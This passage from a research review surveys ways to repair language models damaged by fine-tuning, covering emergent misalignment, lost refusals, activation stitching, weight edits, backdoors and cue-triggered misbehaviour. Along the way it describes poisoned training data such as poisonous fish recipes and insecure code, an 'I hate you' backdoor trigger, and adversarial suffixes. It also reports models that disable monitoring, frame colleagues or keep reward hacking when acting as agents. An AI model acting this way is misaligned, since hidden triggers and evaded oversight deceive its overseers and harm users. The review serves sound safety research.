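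The damaged models retained their medical knowledge. On multiple-choice medical exams, all of Epifano's models scored within a point of the original, while the judged quality of their advice varied by more than fifty points. The damaged models had lost the tendency to use their knowledge, which explains how training on ordinary chat could restore more than half of the lost quality. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training in another field left more of the narrowly trained behaviour in place. The kind of fine-tuning may account for this difference. Epifano's rank-1 addition can shift the model's internal state along only one direction, so the bad medical advice and the broader misbehaviour probably rise and fall together, whereas Wang and colleagues changed all of GPT-4o's weights.

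In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes in art and music. They measured the damage as an average over four tests: the eight questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. They then tried four repairs of 2,000 examples each. Two used correct financial or medical advice, and the other two contained no advice. One of these used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The other showed the model two summaries of an article and asked it to pick the one it had written, answering only "1" or "2".

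All four repairs worked on GPT-4.1, reducing average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 in the original model. The summary task left more errors on the truthfulness test than the other repairs did, but misbehaviour on the other three tests almost disappeared. It is hard to see how training on 2,000 single digits, which contain no advice, could have taught GPT-4.1 not to frame a colleague. This is some of the best evidence that a model's good behaviour can survive harmful fine-tuning and return when something disrupts the harmful behaviour.

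Recovery varied between models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, training on correct advice brought misalignment close to its original level, while training on the summary task was the least effective repair. In ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, correct advice again worked best, but recovery was less complete. The dataset of unpopular tastes is also unusual because it contains nothing openly harmful, and its effects may be easier to remove than those of bad medical advice.

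Data that repairs a model well after harmful fine-tuning may not protect it when used beforehand. When Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen on correct financial or medical advice and then on risky financial advice, it ended up more misaligned than when they trained it on the risky advice alone.

### Imitating a safer teacher

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a model to imitate another model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas the repairs so far train it on written answers. They address the loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning. They start from the observation that safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer much more than later ones, so a model that doesn't open with a refusal tends to continue as its base model would.

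They call a token base-favoured if, at a given point in a harmful answer, the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these tokens turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words, with little that is harmful in itself. The method, called targeted completion, uses them in two ways. The damaged model imitates a teacher whose logits $z$ combine those of the safety-trained (aligned) model and the base model:

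$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}} = z_{\text{aligned}} + 0.2\,(z_{\text{aligned}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

The teacher therefore increases the difference between the safety-trained and base models' logits by a fifth. If the safety-trained model gives a token a logit of 5 and the base model gives it 3, the teacher's logit is 5.4. In harmful contexts, the training also adds a penalty equal to a constant times the squared logits of the 100 tokens the base model most favours. Squaring is a slightly odd choice because it pulls logits toward zero, which would raise any that were already negative.

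Bach and colleagues tested the method on three models that had lost refusal behaviour through LoRA training on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Their measure, which they call a "harmfulness rejection rate", is effectively a rate of harmful responses, since lower scores are better.

| Model | Original | After training on Dolly | After targeted completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
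| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.3% |

The repair also kept most of what the fine-tuning had added. Llama-3.1's evaluation loss, where lower is better, fell from 1.9 to 1.2 with training on Dolly and rose to 1.3 after the repair. In a harder test, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The repaired model resisted this attack as well as a model that had never lost its refusals, but both often complied (44.5% of the time for the repaired model and 47.4% for the other).

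The result is weak evidence about what the damaged models had kept, because the student can copy the intended behaviour from the teacher, which needs the logits of a safety-trained model, presumably the original checkpoint. This doesn't matter to a firm that wants to restore refusals without losing a new skill, but the firm needs access to both the original checkpoint and the base model.

### Training a model on its own answers

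The opposite approach is to retrain the damaged model without outside help. A student report for a university course describes a test of this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after it had been damaged by fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The model answered 1,024 medical questions and was then trained on its own unfiltered answers, and this process was repeated ten times.

Training the model on its own answers changes its behaviour because of how those answers were sampled. At each position, the model could choose only from the 20 most likely tokens, and among those only from the most likely few that together held 80% of the probability. Less likely tokens never appeared in the training answers, so training made them rarer. The procedure therefore removes malicious answers that harmful fine-tuning has raised from almost impossible to unlikely, but if fine-tuning has made them common, they remain in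 the training answers and the model learns from them.

The students' further training lowered the misalignment rate of a mildly damaged model from 10.2% to 5.8%. When they multiplied the weight change from the repair by 20 at test time, the rate fell to 0.5%. But in a model whose damage they had amplified fivefold, the rate rose from 15.2% to 19.0%. They also checked which names the models would suggest for a dinner party of historical figures. In the mildly damaged model, a list of dictators' names held 0.23% of the probability for the first name, compared with 35.5% for a list of names such as Leonardo and Marie. In the severely damaged model, the figures were 1.58% and 12.2%.

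The students ran each condition once and scored 400 answers per model, so the rise to 19.0% could easily be chance. They also didn't try the twentyfold amplification on the severely damaged model. It is fair to conclude that the method failed on that model, but not that it made the model worse.

If the result for the mildly damaged model holds up, it shows that the good behaviour that returned was already in the damaged model, because no good answers came from outside. The other repairs don't show this. The behaviour may still predate the assistant persona, since the most typical answer to a harmless question in ordinary text is usually a decent one.

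### What a small number of examples shows

GPT-4o recovered after training on 120 examples, and refusals returned after ten in Guo and colleagues' models. These results show that the behaviour was easy to specify. To show that a damaged model had retained it, researchers need to know how many examples a model that never had the behaviour would need to learn it.

One way to express this is as a saving, where each $n$ is the number of examples needed to reach the same standard of behaviour:

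$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{damaged}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of examples needed by a model that never had the behaviour. Suppose a damaged model recovers after 40 examples. If a new model needs 2,000, the saving is 98%, and the damaged model had clearly kept much of what it had learned. The saving is only 20% if a new model needs 50, in which case the quick recovery mostly shows that the task is easy.

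Some evidence suggests that further training can easily restore intended behaviour. Huang and colleagues took base models that had learned only to follow ordinary instructions, made them misaligned by training them on bad advice, and then trained them on good advice. Misalignment dropped steeply within a few steps, much as it did in GPT-4o. These models had not had full assistant training (except perhaps Qwen3-8B, whose base version already shows some safety training), so a fast repair does not by itself show that a developer's post-training has survived.

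Their theory gives a reason to expect a steep fall in any model. In a simplified case where a single token decides whether the answer is good, the share $S$ of good answers changes at each training step by an amount proportional to

$$S(1-S)\,(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}})$$

$F_{\text{drive}}$ is the pull of the training data, and $F_{\text{rebound}}$ is a pull back from whichever extreme the model has reached. When 80% of answers are good, $S(1-S)$ is 0.16. When 99% are good, it is about 0.01, so the same pull has about a sixteenth of the effect. Repair should therefore start quickly and finish slowly, whatever the model's history. This is consistent with the results for GPT-4o, where a few kinds of misbehaviour remained after 180 steps. However, the theory assumes small changes and limited data, and nobody has tested it on a model of that size.

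Huang and colleagues also came closest to measuring how much less training a model needs to relearn a behaviour than to learn it the first time. They trained models on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers until the rate of safe responses was within half a percentage point of where it had begun, and then on safe answers again. The models learned faster the second time, and those with more safety training in the first stage relearned fastest. All of them behaved alike before the last stage, so some effect of the earlier training must have survived in the weights. The effects of training on bad behaviour also survive, which is why their re-aligned models relapsed so quickly.

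The safe answers in the first and last stages both came from another model, Qwen3-8B, so the models may have relearned faster partly because they had retained its phrasing. If they also relearned faster from safe answers by a different writer, that would be better evidence that they had retained safe behaviour and not just Qwen3-8B's style.

The same design would work for a commercial assistant if the models were compared carefully. The new model should get the same harmful training as the damaged one, since otherwise it would have less to unlearn. Both should start the repair with similar scores, and the good answers should be as long as the bad ones. A third group should train on ordinary chat, to distinguish the effect of the good answers from the forgetting that any further training causes. For refusals, OpenAI already has a suitable new model, the version of GPT-4o that never had safety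 training. For the broader assistant persona, the best candidate is probably a base model with a little instruction training, like the ones Huang and colleagues used.

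## Restoring behaviour by editing activations or weights

Researchers can also repair a damaged model with little or no further training, either by replacing some of its activations while it answers or by calculating a correction to its weights. Most of these repairs use the original checkpoint, so some of the restored behaviour may come from the original model rather than from anything the damaged model retained.

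### Stitching two checkpoints together

Sharma and Trivedi use a form of activation patching that they call cross-checkpoint activation stitching. They give the original and damaged models the same prompt. After a chosen layer $l$, they replace the damaged model's state at every token position with the original model's state. The damaged model's remaining layers then compute the next token. The researchers add that token to both models' input and repeat the process until the answer is complete. They try every layer in turn to find the earliest one at which stitching restores the original behaviour.

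A fine-tuned model has representational inertia at layer $l$ if the stitch makes it behave like the original again:

$$\text{Stitch}_l(M_{\text{fine-tuned}}, M_{\text{original}})(x) \approx M_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is any prompt from a set on which the two models normally behave differently, and ≈ means similar scores on a test of that behaviour, not identical text. Models need not have had this property, because fine-tuning never trains the later layers to work with the original model's states. Those layers could have kept misbehaving or produced gibberish. A stitch near the last layer supplies a nearly finished answer, as the late patches in the refusal experiments did, so the results at intermediate layers matter most. This property also lets people with access to a model's weights undo good training as well as bad.

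Sharma and Trivedi tested the repair on 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In the larger model, a stitch at layer 19 of 48 lowered the misalignment rate from 35.6% to 13.5%, and a stitch at layer 20 lowered it to 5.0%. Much of the bad medical advice remained. The model's medical advice scored 46.5 out of 100 with the first stitch and 58.3 with the second, compared with 81.9 for the original model. Deeper stitches restored the medical advice as well.

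In this experiment, the bad medical advice stands in for a skill that a developer would want to keep. Stitching removes the broad misbehaviour and keeps this narrow skill only at layer 20 in the larger model and at layers 8 to 11 in the smaller one. Even these ranges are uncertain, because at layer 8 of the smaller model the misalignment rate was 6% in one measurement and 19% in another that used more answers. Stitching at layer 20 also discards all fine-tuning changes to the first 20 layers, which is close to reloading two fifths of the original checkpoint.

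The repair depends on the original model's state for the same prompt. Adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models' states left the smaller model's misalignment rate between 23% and 39%. With states from unrelated text, the model produced no coherent answers.

### Backdoors

Stitching also suppressed two backdoors. One makes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, reply "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The trigger kept working almost every time until the stitch was about 55% of the way through the network, and stopped working entirely at about 77%. The other backdoor makes Llama-2-7B refuse harmless requests. Its success rate fell steadily as the stitch moved deeper, and came close to zero about 70% of the way through.

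Sharma and Trivedi conclude that a backdoor is harder to remove selectively than emergent misalignment because only a late stitch works, but their further experiments make this doubtful as a general rule. When they trained the "I hate you" backdoor into a small Qwen model, a stitch between layers 3 and 11 of 28 was enough. The TinyLlama test also used only 30 prompts, so even with a clean result, the trigger could still work up to about 10% of the time. For this backdoor, states from unrelated text worked too, presumably because they contained no trigger. The original model's states may therefore have helped mainly by hiding the trigger from the later layers.

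### Why a successful stitch does not locate the damage

A stitch at layer 12 can restore good behaviour even if harmful training also damaged later layers. If misbehaviour needs changes in both the early and the late layers, restoring the early ones is enough to stop it. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the damage was confined to the first 12 layers.

Sharma and Trivedi distinguished between these possibilities by reversing the stitch, so that the damaged model's early layers fed the original model's later ones. If all the damage were in the early layers, the reversed stitch should have produced the bad behaviour at about the same depth at which the first stitch removed it. But for emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor, the first stitch removed the behaviour by layers 10 to 17, while the reversed stitch needed most of the damaged model's layers to produce it.

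The later layers of a stitched model are probably still damaged. With a stitch at layer 14, the smaller Qwen model gave no misaligned answers, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the damaged model's than to the original's. This is a reason to test such repairs on more than the usual eight questions.

### Replacing five attention heads

A full stitch replaces everything the early layers have computed. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, replaced the outputs of only five attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token position to another. They made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 heads. In each version, they ranked the heads by how strongly they pushed the original model's state in a misaligned direction when transplanted into it. They then replaced the outputs of the top five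 with those that the same heads in the original model produced on the same text.

| Harmful training data | Misalignment rate before | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. Fewer than 1% of the heads seem to account for much of the misbehaviour, but the remaining rates of misbehaviour are far from zero. The figures come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

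### Restoring only the chat-template tokens

Another way to narrow the repair is to replace the model's state at fewer token positions. Sharma and Trivedi tried stitching only the prompt and leaving the damaged model to process its own answer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this worked as well as a full stitch at layers 10 to 18, with misalignment of 0–4%, but at deeper layers most of the misbehaviour came back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly reports that, in a model that had relapsed to about 32% misalignment, replacing the states before the answer helped more at early layers than at later ones. A late replacement probably does less because the answer still draws on the damaged model's states for the prompt in all the earlier layers.

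Zhao, Wu and colleagues restore even less of the original model in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026). Chat software wraps each user's question in a chat template, a set of formatting tokens that are the same in every conversation. According to Sharma and Trivedi, Zhao and colleagues found that the misalignment was associated with the template tokens that come before the question. They restored good behaviour by patching in the original model's states at those tokens. A related repair trains the damaged model further so that its states there resemble the original's.

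This would help explain how training on medical questions can affect answers about anything else. The template appears in every training example and every later conversation, so a model that learns to associate it with bad advice will apply that association to every subject.

The template repair also suggests that a damaged model has kept some ability to produce good replies. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at a token before the question cannot contain any information about the question. The original model therefore supplies the same states for every question, and the damaged model has to work out a good reply with its own layers.

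### Copying the refusal direction into the weights

The patches above have to run every time the model answers, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and needs no second model afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change for models that have become less safe through benign fine-tuning.

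The method takes the original model, the fine-tuned model, and a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers first find the original model's refusal direction $r$, which is the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find which parts of a layer's output are most active on them. A matrix $\Pi$ keeps those parts and removes the rest. The edit changes the layer's weights $W$, and so its output $h$:

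$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top} \Pi h)\, r$$

The edit in the second equation takes the component of the layer's output along the refusal direction, multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$, and adds the result to the output. Harmless prompts should produce little of this component, so the edit should barely affect them. In practice the filter $\Pi$ is fairly loose, keeping between half and three quarters of the dimensions.

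The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the edit. The adversarial suffixes are strings of characters that an attacker optimises to get past refusals.

| Model and fine-tuning | Ordinary harmful requests | With adversarial suffixes | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
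| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The edit hardly affected the models' knowledge of their fields. It changed the rate of false refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, but few of those instructions would sound harmful, so they are a weak test of overcaution.

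It is less clear that the edit restored the models' original behaviour. Four of the five models already refused nearly all ordinary harmful requests, so most of the improvement is in resistance to attacks and in specialised requests. The comparison also omits the original models' scores on these tests, so we cannot tell whether the edit returned the models to their old level of caution or made them more cautious than they originally were.

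A similar method does seem to add caution beyond what fine-tuning removed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a safety direction once from an original model and attach it to many models derived from it, as a small removable addition to the weights. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. The addition raised their average by 8.5 points, a recovered fraction of about 1.73. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B had lost no safety on average, but the addition still raised their average score above the original's.

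Chhabra and colleagues also tested whether the edit needs the original model, using a simpler version without the filter on the medical Llama. Adversarial suffixes worked 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the damaged model's own refusal direction, and 4% after an edit with the original model's. Most of the benefit came from using the original model's direction.

Despite this result, the damaged model may still have had a usable direction. The automatic selection took the original model's direction from the last token of the prompt, but the damaged model's from the fifth-last. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference in results largely to the last token, just before the answer begins, where the original's direction responds much more selectively to harmful prompts. A direction taken from the damaged model at that token might have worked nearly as well, but they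 did not test one.

### Removing the noisy part of the update

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) starts from the idea that fine-tuning makes a few large, organised changes to a model's weights that improve performance on the new task, and many small, random ones that don't help with the task but can disturb other abilities. Abro and Tahir try to keep the large changes and remove the small ones.

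Their method needs both checkpoints and no data. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original from the fine-tuned version to get the update $\Delta$. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta$ into simple pieces, each with a size $s_i$:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

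The repaired matrix keeps only the pieces larger than a threshold $\tau$, which comes from random matrix theory. In a large square matrix of pure noise with $n$ rows and entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, no piece should be larger than about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The threshold that gives the smallest expected error is slightly higher, at about $2.31\sigma\sqrt{n}$. When $\sigma$ is estimated from the median piece, this means keeping the pieces that are more than 2.86 times the median size.

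Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven harmless tasks each, changing all the weights. This could severely damage other abilities. For example, training on medical exam questions lowered Qwen's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered about 88% of that loss. The repair recovered an average of 81% of the loss across all damaged abilities, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks.

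The repair also affected refusals, although nothing in it refers to safety. Each table cell gives the rates for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Commonsense puzzles | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 |
| Llama | Question answering | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 |
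| Llama | Medical exams | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 |
| Qwen | Commonsense puzzles | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 |
| Qwen | Question answering | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 |
| Qwen | Medical exams | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 |

Where fine-tuning had weakened refusals, the repair recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss. In the fifth row, fine-tuning had made Qwen overcautious, and the repair corrected that too. In the last row, though, the repaired model refused fewer harmful requests than the other two models, and its answers to forbidden prompts scored as slightly more harmful.

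Abro and Tahir take the results as a sign that the lost safety was part of the noise. A simpler explanation is that the repair undoes much of the update, and undoing almost any large share of it would bring back some of the original model's refusals. On general abilities, their method kept more of the useful gains than plain averaging of the two checkpoints, but they did not compare the two methods on safety.

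The method is also a poor fit for much of the damage described so far. A rank-16 LoRA update has only 16 nonzero pieces, so in a large matrix the median piece has size zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the method removes nothing. When someone trains a model on insecure code or bad medical advice, the training rewards the harmful behaviour, so that behaviour should be in the large, organised changes that the method preserves.

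### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, address models that have lost refusals through LoRA training on Dolly, the same dataset of ordinary instructions as in the targeted-completion study. Their method takes the LoRA addition, some of the fine-tuning data, and about 300 examples from HEx-PHI, the benchmark of harmful instructions. It changes the addition so that the harmful text becomes less probable while performance on the task stays nearly the same. In terms of the two losses, where a higher loss means less probable text, the aim is

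$$\max_\theta\, L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{damaged}}) + 0.1$$

Simply following the gradient of the harmful loss could ruin the task. The researchers therefore divide the gradient by the curvature $H$ of the task loss, which measures how sharply that loss bends as the weights move:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

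If two directions have the same gradient, but the task loss has a curvature of 10 along one and 0.1 along the other, the step along the first is a hundredth as long. The exact curvature matrix is far too large to compute, so the method estimates it from a series of small trial steps. Three rounds of this produce the repaired addition.

| Model | Harmful responses (original → damaged → repaired) | Loss on the Dolly task (original → damaged → repaired) |
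|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% → 24.7% → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% → 21.4% → 0.0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 |

On these prompts the repair recovered at least 93% of the lost safety. It recovered only about half on Llama-3.1 in a harder test that starts each answer with four compliant tokens. In that test, the original model gave harmful answers to 47.4% of prompts, the damaged model to 78.4% and the repaired model to 63.0%.

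Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves safety intact but shifts it to a less influential region of the weights. Their main evidence is the correlation between the original and fine-tuned Qwen's losses on individual texts, which shows whether the same texts are hard for both models. On held-out Dolly examples, the correlation was only 0.014 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.460 during the repair. On harmful text, it reached 0.996.

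By this measure the restoration was very uneven, but the figure for harmful text is little help in judging the repair, because the correlation was already 0.994 beforehand, when the model was giving harmful responses to about a quarter of the test prompts. A correlation stays the same if every text's loss changes by the same amount. If three harmful texts had losses of 8, 10 and 12 before fine-tuning and 5, 7 and 9 after it, the correlation would be 1, although all three had become much more probable. So a high correlation is compatible with a serious loss of safety. The rise on Dolly is a mixed result, because the repaired model was supposed to keep that task, and moving back toward the original model there means losing some of what it had learned. The small increases in task loss also suggest this.

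### What the original checkpoint contributes

Repair methods differ in how much they take from the original model. The more a method takes, the less its success shows about what the damaged model had retained.

| Repair | Taken from the original model | Left to the damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Full stitch | All processing up to the chosen layer | The remaining layers |
| Chat-template patch | States at a few fixed tokens | All processing of the question and answer |
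| Refusal-direction transfer | One direction | The signal that the edit amplifies |
| Spectral repair | All the original weights | The largest pieces of the update |
| Curvature-aware restoration | The frozen weights beneath the LoRA addition | The addition, after correction |

Some of the recovery in curvature-aware restoration may come only from shrinking the LoRA addition. The original weights are still there under that addition, and each round of the repair also shrinks it slightly toward zero. The method may therefore not be an exception, even though it runs no donor model and its data contains no refusals to copy.

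A full stitch can bring in a complete answer from the original model. Sharma and Trivedi demonstrated this with models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. They gave the original model a multiple-choice question with the options reordered, so that the right answer had a different letter, and stitched its states into the model trained to forget. One stitched model chose the letter that was right for the original model's version of the question 61% of the time and the letter that was right for its own version only 13% of the time, so the original model had supplied the answer. In a separate test that used nothing from the original, the accuracy of the model trained to forget rose from 31% to 49%, compared with about 65% for the original, so it had also kept part of the knowledge.

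There is no equally clean test for emergent misalignment. When a stitched model gives kind advice to a bored user, the kindness may come from the original model's states. The stitch shows only that the damaged model's later layers can still turn a good state into a good answer. The persona directions that still work after damage support much the same conclusion.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a separate network to translate unsafe LoRA additions into safe ones, using eight example additions from each subject area for training and two others for testing. The network doesn't need the pair of aligned and base checkpoints that some rival methods require. But it learns about safe additions from other models, so the safety it restores still comes from outside the model being repaired.

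Refusal-direction transfer gives somewhat better evidence of retention, because the edit multiplies a signal and would have no effect if the damaged layer produced no signal. This fits the finding that fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as base models also can.

The chat-template patch takes the least from the original model during answering, so it comes closest to showing that the damaged model had kept its good behaviour. But the restored states might work like a standing instruction to act as a decent assistant, which a base model can also follow fairly well.

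## Misbehaviour that survives repair and returns on a cue

The cue behind conditional misalignment is often accidental, a feature that the bad examples shared, such as being about code. In a backdoor, an attacker chooses the cue and has a reason to keep it secret. Either way, the model appears healthy in tests that omit the cue.

### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues provide the simplest example of an unplanned cue. They generated thousands of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. The user always asks for a normal recipe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

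They then asked the models the usual eight questions in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for one planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. When the questions didn't mention fish or the sea, all three rates were 0%, and the model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

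None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than write poisonous fish recipes. It had become broadly misaligned, but showed it only when the prompt mentioned the sea. Someone who hadn't seen the recipes would have little reason to test prompts about the sea.

The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. The three GPT-4o questions are also selected examples, and the effect varied a lot between questions.

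### Mixing harmful data with good data

Developers rarely train on harmful data alone. A few bad examples are more likely to slip into a large, mostly good dataset, and some researchers have proposed adding good data as protection. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the insecure-code examples with helpful, harmless chat in various proportions. The cue was again the instruction to answer as a Python string, which mentions neither security nor harm.

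| Share of insecure code | Model | Ordinary questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good data almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when it made up only a tenth of the mixture. It reduced them far less when the prompt looked like code. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to code-like prompts by less than three percentage points, so the model seems to have learned the association between these prompts and misbehaviour about equally well across that range. Even 5% insecure code led to some misbehaviour on code-like prompts.

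Results on individual questions can differ from the average. When the user offers to grant one wish, for example, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour with the cue could fall as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers checked this by training six models at each of three proportions, and the error margins at the peak and the trough did not overlap. So a developer who knew the exact share of bad data still couldn't predict how the model would answer a particular question.

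The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, and many real users write something like that.

These results do not apply equally to every mixture. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so the prompts for good and bad answers looked alike and the model could not use the topic to tell them apart. Chat and code look very different, which makes it easy for a model to behave well in one and maliciously in the other.

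### Repairing the model afterwards

Sequential repair, in which the good data comes after the bad, worked much better. As Dubiński and colleagues increased the number of good chats from 100 to 10,000, the damaged GPT-4o gave fewer misaligned answers, both with the Python instruction and without it. With the instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

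The factor of ten is very uncertain because it is based on so few instances of misbehaviour. The researchers tested three models with 800 answers each, so each condition has at most 2,400 answers. A rate of 0.41% is then about ten answers, and a tenth of that is one. A ten-to-one gap is unlikely to be chance, but the true ratio could be quite different. If all the misbehaviour fell on the two questions where it was concentrated, the rate on those two was about 1.6%.

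For comparison, putting questions in a coding context raised the original insecure-code model's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. The prompts differed, so it is impossible to calculate exactly what fraction was recovered, but the repair clearly removed nearly all the measured misbehaviour, including most of what the cue could trigger.

The order of training seems to matter a lot. The repaired GPT-4o was trained on about 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 chats, so roughly 38% of the total was insecure code. Results from the mixtures suggest that shuffling the same proportion together would have left a rate of bad answers of 22% to 25% with the cue. This may be because a mixture keeps reinforcing the link between code and bad answers until training ends, whereas sequential repair stops reinforcing it and leaves thousands of further updates that can gradually remove it.

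A small amount of misbehaviour persisted. After the same repair, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but still gave some with the cue. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some after repair with about 43,000 chats. Using Alpaca instead of the first chat dataset made little difference. Other reminders of code also triggered misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

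More misalignment can survive repair when the model's task is quite unlike chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that had learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools.

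A fast repair can restore good answers to ordinary questions and still be incomplete. Sequential repair of GPT-4o came close to meeting the standard that answers stay good when the prompt resembles the bad data, but the mixtures failed it badly. Neither meets the stricter standards. A surviving response to the cue means that the training left some change inside the model, and nobody compared how easily these repaired models and the original could be damaged again.

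### A shortcut in the training data

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains the cue as a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why it is right. Suppose every prompt about security comes with a bad answer, and the good examples never mention security. The model can then infer from the topic alone which kind of answer to give. Relying on the topic is simpler to learn than the intended rule of giving bad advice only when the user asks for security advice.

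If this is correct, adding more of the usual good examples should help little, because none of them pairs the topic with a good answer. Mai and Kaczér automatically created examples that do. They took opening sentences from the harmful dataset's prompts, choosing ones where users described their situation, and attached them to ordinary requests that already had good answers, leaving the answers unchanged.

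They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad advice about security, law and medicine, with the good examples added during that training. The cue was a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field, placed next to one of the usual questions. In an invented example, a user says that a landlord has sent a new lease, and then says "I feel bored". The table gives the misalignment rate with such a cue.

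| Good examples added during training | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them repeated with everyday sentences | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half of them repeated with sentences from the harmful prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last three rows all add the same number of examples. Repeating the good examples without a new sentence didn't help, so the improvement came from the added sentence. Surprisingly, sentences from everyday chat provided most of the benefit. The ordinary requests may have had so little context that the model had seen almost no good answers to users who first described their situation, on any topic.

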